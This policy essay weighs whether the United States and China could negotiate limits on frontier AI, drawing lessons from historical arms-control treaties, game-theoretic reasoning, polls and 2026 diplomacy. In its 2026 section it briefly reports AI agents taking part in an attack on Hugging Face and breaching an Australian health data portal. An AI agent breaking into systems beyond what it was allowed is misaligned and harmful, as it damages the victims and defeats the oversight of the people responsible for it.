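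Leicht cites the Treaty of Versailles as a warning about rushed diplomacy, because leaders set aside expert advice that conflicted with the public's wish to punish Germany. Historians disagree about how much the treaty contributed to the collapse of German democracy, but the risk he describes is real. If experts start work only after an AI disaster, they will be advising leaders who face an angry public, and their advice may come too late.

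### Which details can wait?

These cases suggest separating what experts can find out from what governments have to trade. The two are often parts of the same clause.

| Subject | What experts should prepare early | What governments can leave for bargaining |
|---|---|---|
| Chip records | Counting methods and tests of their accuracy | Who sees the records, and when |
| Training limits | How to count operations, and how fast a limit becomes outdated | The limit itself, and any exceptions |
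| Inspections | Devices that both sides have tried to break | The number of visits and the notice required |
| Breaches | Estimates of how long a violation would take | Penalties, votes and vetoes |
| Duration | Tests of whether developers can control a model | The length of the agreement and the terms for leaving |

Even a simple numerical limit on operations needs technical work, because operations can be counted in different ways. AI chips can do more operations per second when they calculate with shorter, less precise numbers. A developer could try to stay under a limit by choosing the most favourable way of counting. The draft by Scher and colleagues counts either the total operations or their equivalent in a standard 16-bit format, whichever is higher. That rule would be useful whether governments set the limit at 10²⁴ FLOP or a thousand times higher.

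Negotiations can begin with some terms unsettled, but those terms still matter. Disputes over the order of steps and over vetoes helped to defeat the Baruch Plan, and the requirement that 44 listed states ratify the nuclear test ban treaty still keeps it from entering into force. Researchers can help by working out what each option would do, such as how often a veto would block a change to an outdated limit, without having to choose one option and present it as the treaty.

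### When early rules turn out to be wrong

The Acheson-Lilienthal report wrongly stated that plutonium, like uranium, could be "denatured", or mixed with other isotopes that made it unsuitable for bombs, so that national governments could safely run some reactors. Denaturing works fairly well for uranium, but in 1962 the United States exploded a device made with lower-grade plutonium, which showed that it was a poor safeguard for plutonium. If the world had adopted the plan in 1946, states might have acquired reactors under rules that treated usable bomb material as harmless.

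Leaving the details until later does not remove this danger. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 required most members to accept inspections but left the specifics to later agreements with the IAEA, which completed a model text in 1971. Inspections under that model focused on material that states had declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had hidden a weapons programme, part of it at a site they had regularly visited. The IAEA approved a stronger model in 1997, but states may decline to adopt it.

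Negotiators of an AI agreement could make a similar mistake by assuming that dangerous capabilities always require large training runs. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their draft depends heavily on the current way of building AI, and they see early signs of change in models that use more computation when they answer. Scholefield and colleagues try to reduce this risk by combining measures that governments could adopt now with a structure that can adapt to new research. But changing a rule requires a decision, which a party that benefits from the outdated rule may block.

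Negotiators therefore have to make the procedure for correcting a rule among the first things they discuss, even if they leave the rule itself until later. They could make technical definitions expire unless the parties renewed them, or let experts revise a counting method without renegotiating the limits. For the more political terms, researchers could draft two or three versions of each clause, such as a voting rule with and without a veto. A short proposal for a crisis could then include whichever version the governments involved were willing to sign.

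## What would make governments negotiate in earnest?

Clauses drafted in advance matter only once governments want an agreement enough to give something up for it. Officials can say they want one while giving up almost nothing, so their speeches are poor evidence of what governments want. How governments use staff, money and concessions is better evidence.

### Six signs of serious negotiation

Governments that negotiated seriously in the past usually did most of the following:

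1. They chose a negotiator with authority to make a deal. In July 1963 President Kennedy sent Averell Harriman to Moscow to conclude a nuclear test ban, and Harriman had an agreed text in under two weeks.
2. They employed permanent technical staff. The United States created an Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in 1961.
3. They paid for verification. Washington began a research programme on detecting nuclear tests, called Vela, in 1959. It launched the first Vela satellites a week after the 1963 ban took effect.
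4. They put intelligence agencies to work for the negotiators. In 1921 American codebreakers read Tokyo's instructions to its delegates at the Washington naval conference. Japan was asking for 70% of the American battleship tonnage, but the messages revealed that it would settle for 60%.
5. They exchanged draft texts. Britain and the United States put forward a draft of a limited test ban in August 1962, almost a year before the Soviet Union accepted one.
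6. They traded something of value. To end the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy promised to remove American missiles from Turkey.

Kennedy made that promise privately, and it stayed secret for years. The lack of a public record is therefore weak evidence that nothing is happening, especially for intelligence work and private offers. The ratings in the table are based on what the United States and China have made public.

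| Sign | United States | China | What is not public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiator with a mandate | Partly: Scott Bessent, within trade talks | Partly: He Lifeng, within trade talks | Whether either may discuss limits |
| Permanent technical staff | None announced | None announced | Who would answer the incident channel |
| Budget for verification | None announced | None announced | Classified spending on both sides |
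| Intelligence tasking | Unclear: the intelligence director leads an AI task force | Unclear: the security minister has written about AI risks | Any order to help monitor an agreement |
| Draft texts | Weak: a summary that closely matches China's | Weak: a summary that closely matches America's | Any confidential drafts |
| Trade of value | None on AI | None on AI | Private offers |

Both countries do best on the first sign. Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met Vice-Premier He Lifeng and the trade negotiator Li Chenggang in New York on 20 September. The Business Times' *Bessent hails ‘very successful’ China talks on AI, trade* reports that Bessent proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of national security incidents and wanted "a shared vision of common goals and common threats". China's commerce ministry called the meeting the first AI dialogue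 and placed it under the two countries' economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026).

Trade negotiators can offer tariff cuts and other concessions that an AI specialist cannot. But Greer said export controls were not on the agenda for AI, which removed the concession China has asked for most often. The United States then tightened those controls three days before the leaders met in Shenzhen. China hasn't publicly offered anything comparable either, such as limits on its companies' open-weight releases.

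The American task force is harder to rate. On 4 October, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, and three other officials. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) reports that Bessent and Vice President JD Vance also belong to it. In his post, printed in AFP's *US Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton To Head Trump's New 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026), Trump gives the force the job of keeping America in the lead and dealing with companies, consumers and religious organisations, but doesn't mention talks with China.

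The force could still help an agreement indirectly. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* says it has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, which puts the deadline around the start of February 2027. STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026), citing Reuters, says the force will also examine how companies report AI breaches and other incidents. If it recommends compulsory reporting, Washington will be closer to having information it could send through an incident channel.

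Washington and Beijing move faster on subjects they find easier. At the same summit in May, they agreed on a Board of Trade and an AI dialogue. The board held its first meeting by video on 13 November and was then preparing a meeting of its agriculture working group, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The two militaries' working group on crisis communication met for the fourth time on 2 and 3 November, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). Six months after the summit, the AI dialogue had a name and had held one session inside the trade talks, but it had no published staff list or working groups.

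The leaders could also put agreements in writing when they wanted to. In Shenzhen, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued a joint declaration that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", according to News' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026). That was easy because Reagan and Gorbachev had already agreed on the sentence in 1985. But a similar sentence on AI and military decisions would have settled whether China accepts Bessent's account. Xinhua reports that Trump and Xi agreed to draw up an action plan for their relationship, which would be an obvious place for such a sentence.

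Not every deal requires all six signs. An incident channel requires only a mandate, some staff and a short text, while a limit on training would require the rest too. A missing verification budget is therefore strong evidence that the two countries are far from agreeing on a limit, but little evidence about whether they are close to setting up a channel.

### When a race costs too much

In 1921 the United States, Britain and Japan were all building battleships they would rather not have paid for. Japan's navy was taking nearly a third of the national budget, and Britain had heavy war debts. The United States could afford to outbuild both, but Congress didn't want to. It asked the president to seek naval cuts with the other two powers. The Senate approved the request unanimously, and the House approved it by 332 to 4.

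The Washington Naval Treaty of February 1922 allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of battleships and battlecruisers each, and Japan 315,000. It also stopped most new construction of such ships for ten years. Every side gave something up. The United States opened by offering to scrap 15 ships under construction, on which it had already spent more than $330 million. Japan accepted the smaller fleet partly because the United States and Britain promised not to build new fortifications in much of the western Pacific.

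The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the most expensive ships but left room for competition in cheaper ones. It capped the size of cruisers but not their number, so navies built many at the maximum size, and the main naval powers did not agree on totals until 1930. An AI agreement reached mainly to save money might fail in a similar way if it capped huge training runs and companies then competed harder on algorithms.

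The small game about restraint shows why cost can be such a strong motive. At a 5% risk of catastrophe, racing scored 4 if the rival held back and 0 if it raced, while restraint scored 3 and −1. If the expense of racing takes 2 points off a state's score, racing scores only 2 and −2, and restraint is better whatever the rival does. A higher risk of catastrophe never has that effect in the game, because one racer is enough to cause the disaster for both, whereas a state that holds back saves money even if its rival keeps spending.

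So far, frontier AI hasn't put this kind of pressure on governments. Taxpayers bought battleships, which earned nothing, whereas private investors pay for most frontier AI and hope to profit. Frudd (2026) reports in *Bessent* that Trump told Fox News after the Shenzhen summit that he was open to reasonable regulation but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value". In other words, Trump sees the race as an asset. If investors lost confidence, spending might fall without a treaty, but without one it could also rise again.

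Cost would also probably affect China first. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese developers lack money as well as chips. In May he put OpenAI's value at nearly $800 billion and that of leading publicly traded Chinese AI companies at about $20 billion. Americans who expect China to run short of money have a reason to keep competing. The strongest cost pressure in the United States may instead come from voters who object to data centres, which became a prominent subject in the 2026 midterm campaigns.

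### What followed the Cuban missile crisis

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 is the best-known case of a scare that led to agreements. One of Nikita Khrushchev's letters took about half a day to reach Washington during the crisis, and he had his final offer read out on Moscow radio to save time. In June 1963 the American and Soviet governments agreed to set up a direct line. In August they and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which banned all nuclear tests except those underground, and the US Senate approved it in September by 80 votes to 19.

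The Cuban missile crisis frightened both leaders with the same danger, and each then saw the other step back from it, which gave them an unusually good basis for trust. An agreement on nuclear tests was also nearly ready, because their officials had been negotiating one since 1958. Tests in the atmosphere were unpopular because they left radioactive strontium in milk, and other countries could detect them from a distance. A similar fright in 1955, before those talks began, might have produced much less.

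China and France refused to sign the Partial Test Ban Treaty, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964. The United States carried out well over half of its nuclear tests after signing, all of them underground. Soviet leaders concluded from the Cuban missile crisis that they needed more missiles, and their intercontinental force grew from a few dozen in 1962 to more than 1,000 by 1970. The crisis made a nuclear war by misunderstanding less likely and led to less radioactive fallout, but it didn't slow the arms race. The first limits on long-range missiles came ten years after the crisis.

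### Military judgement, public opinion and verification

Governments also give up weapons that their armed forces no longer value. In November 1969 Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons after a review found that they had little military use for a country with nuclear weapons. That cleared the way for the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. The Soviet Union signed it but secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, so a change of mind on one side wasn't enough to end such programmes.

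Military opinion on AI is moving in the opposite direction in both China and the US. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's armed forces want AI to help them decide and act faster than an enemy. Frudd reports that on 30 September the US secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones. Commanders might change their minds if the systems proved unreliable in combat. Liao expects fatal mistakes to happen "repeatedly until a catastrophic error forces everyone to reconsider".

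American voters are much warier. In an Associated Press-NORC poll, 64% of adults said that AI was developing too fast, 27% that the pace was about right and 8% that it was too slow. About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). Slightly under half said the same about competing with China, and 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of AI. The poll ran from 24 to 28 September, just after the UN debates and during Xi's visit (Pointer, *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast*, 2026).

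However, Americans already had this worry in 2023. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) reported that 72% of voters in a July YouGov poll preferred to slow AI down. TIME's *Voters Value Safe AI Growth Over China Competition* reported a June 2024 poll on a question closer to the subject of an agreement. Half of the voters wanted the United States to use its lead to prevent any country from building a powerful AI system, through safety restrictions and testing, while 23% preferred to build one as fast as possible and gain a decisive advantage over China. Both polls came from the AI Policy Institute, which favours caution, and its questions differ from AP-NORC's, so the numbers can't establish a trend. But if most Americans already wanted a slower pace in 2023, their opinion alone was not enough to start a negotiation.

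In 1921, Congress could act directly on public opinion because it paid for the battleships. It doesn't pay for frontier models, so it would have to pass a law restricting companies, and judging by the AP-NORC poll, neither party would gain much by trying. Pointer reports that 23% of adults trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% the Republicans, and 39% neither. Chinese leaders may feel even less public pressure. In a survey by the accounting firm KPMG that Axios cited in 2023, 86% of people in China were confident that their government could regulate AI, compared with 49% in the United States.

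Better verification removes one reason to refuse an agreement, but it doesn't make governments want one. In 1963, leaders who badly wanted a nuclear test ban limited it to tests they could already detect. Two governments that wanted an AI agreement as badly might start by restricting the public release of dangerous models, which anyone can observe, and leave hidden research for later.

### How much changed in 2026?

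There was plenty of alarm about AI in 2026, so the year is a fair test of whether alarm leads to negotiation. People in industry and government saw Anthropic's Mythos model as a cyberweapon that could get into government databases, banks and health systems. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that, before Trump's visit to Beijing in May, shared alarm over the model had prompted quiet discussions about an emergency channel. Jake Sullivan, who had found the incoming Trump team uninterested in such talks, said that this had "all changed in the past few weeks".

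AI agents have since broken into real systems. Nearly 700 OpenAI agents took part in the July attack on Hugging Face. Australia later said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. The Australian breach crossed a border, so it was the kind of incident a channel between governments is meant to handle. But China was not the victim in either case, and its officials could treat both as an American problem.

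Some of the strongest appeals came from the AI industry. Employees of AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", and Dario Amodei asked developers everywhere to slow down in a September essay. On 21 September, the UN's scientific panel warned that safeguards were "unravelling", and 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control. Two days later, Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face briefed the UN Security Council. The speakers included the head of the company whose agents had carried out the attack and the head of the company they had attacked. They asked for common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents. These details come from *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a halt to the most dangerous AI work.

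Governments' commitments changed far less. By the end of November, the United States and China had agreed to a dialogue, a channel without published rules and, by Bessent's account, human involvement in military decisions. None of this limits what a developer may build. Before the November talks, Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the "low-hanging fruit" was a conversation about how each country saw the risks. Other experts hoped for a first exchange of information about recent incidents, but Xinhua's account of Shenzhen doesn't mention one.

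Trump's language did shift. In late September he said he didn't want to work with Xi on governing AI. After Shenzhen, he said at a press conference that the two had agreed on "joint guardrails", and told Fox News that both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" and would work on them together, according to Frudd. Taken literally, these statements go further than anything Bessent described. But Trump named no rule, and at the same press conference he said that "whoever wins SI wins".

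Alarm may not have caused even the modest results. Relations were improving anyway, with a trade truce and three summits in a year, and AI may have been just one more item on the agenda. In an AFP report carried by The Straits Times, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said Trump's confidence in the American lead "gives him more leeway" to approve talks. If Chan is right, a Chinese breakthrough that frightened Washington might end the dialogue. The officials who spoke to the Los Angeles Times did link the talks to Mythos, so alarm probably explains why AI came up when it did. The wider improvement in relations better explains why the talks survived the summer.

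Governments have also had little time to negotiate. The test ban came nine months after the Cuban missile crisis, and the same interval after the Hugging Face attack ends in April 2027. But Kennedy and Khrushchev already had a draft treaty to return to, while Washington and Beijing have not even published a list of the limits they might discuss.

### How alarm could make things worse

A shock can easily speed up a race. The first Soviet nuclear test, in August 1949, surprised Washington. Five months later, Harry Truman announced that the United States would continue work on a hydrogen bomb, a far more powerful weapon. Some of his scientific advisers had hoped that neither country would build one.

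Bessent reasoned similarly after Shenzhen. He said that "any SI-based attack that you see" comes from Chinese models and that the best defence was for American laboratories to stay at the frontier. The first claim is wrong, since OpenAI's agents carried out the Hugging Face attack. The second would lead to the same policy whoever was to blame. If every incident is a reason to build stronger defensive systems, and those systems can also attack, incidents will speed up the race.

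A serious incident could bring an agreement closer or push it further away, depending on whether governments blamed a runaway system or each other. In the small game, suppose both governments put the risk of catastrophe at 12%, and each sees a 40% chance that the other will hold back. Holding back makes sense only if that chance is above about 71%, so both race. If an incident then persuades them that the risk is 20%, the threshold falls to one-third, and both would hold back if their trust in each other stayed at 40%. But if the incident looked like an attack by the other side, that trust might fall to 25%, and both would still race.

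Mythos had some of both effects. It helped to restart the talks, but it also reminded Chinese developers how far behind they were. Daniel Remler, the former State Department official, told the Los Angeles Times that many were impressed "to the point of despair". Around the same time, a White House memo accused Chinese actors of copying American models on an industrial scale, a charge that Beijing rejects. A government that thinks others are trying to steal its best systems will be slower to let foreign inspectors examine them.

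Governments can also use talks to compete in the AI race. Former American officials told Chow (*Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, 2026) that talks give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. That insight could help calm exaggerated American fears, but the prospect of revealing it also gives Beijing a good reason to send delegates who say very little.

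Treating AI as a security matter may also increase secrecy. While the United Nations was discussing the Baruch Plan in the summer of 1946, Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act, which restricted nuclear information so tightly that the United States stopped sharing it even with Britain, its partner in building the bomb. The following January, Britain decided to build its own bomb. If governments classified AI incidents in the same way, other developers could not learn from them, and outside researchers could not check what had happened. Officials might also hesitate to use the incident channel, because a warning would reveal a capability that their government had classified.

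Clayton's appointment makes this more likely in the United States. An intelligence director's usual job is to find out rivals' secrets and protect American ones, and he told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high", according to Financial Express. But his agencies also have protected communications, the president's attention and staff with security clearances, all of which an incident channel needs. They would also look for hidden data centres if the United States and China ever agreed to a limit. Military officers already run one of the steadier channels between the two countries, with maritime safety meetings in Hawaii in May and Shanghai in November.

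Leaving AI to trade officials carries a different risk, because a quarrel over tariffs could interrupt the talks. The current trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027. A civilian technical office in each country could be better suited to the routine work. It could record incidents, publish what other developers need to know and talk to its counterpart whatever happened to the truce, while intelligence agencies kept the sources and methods they have to protect.
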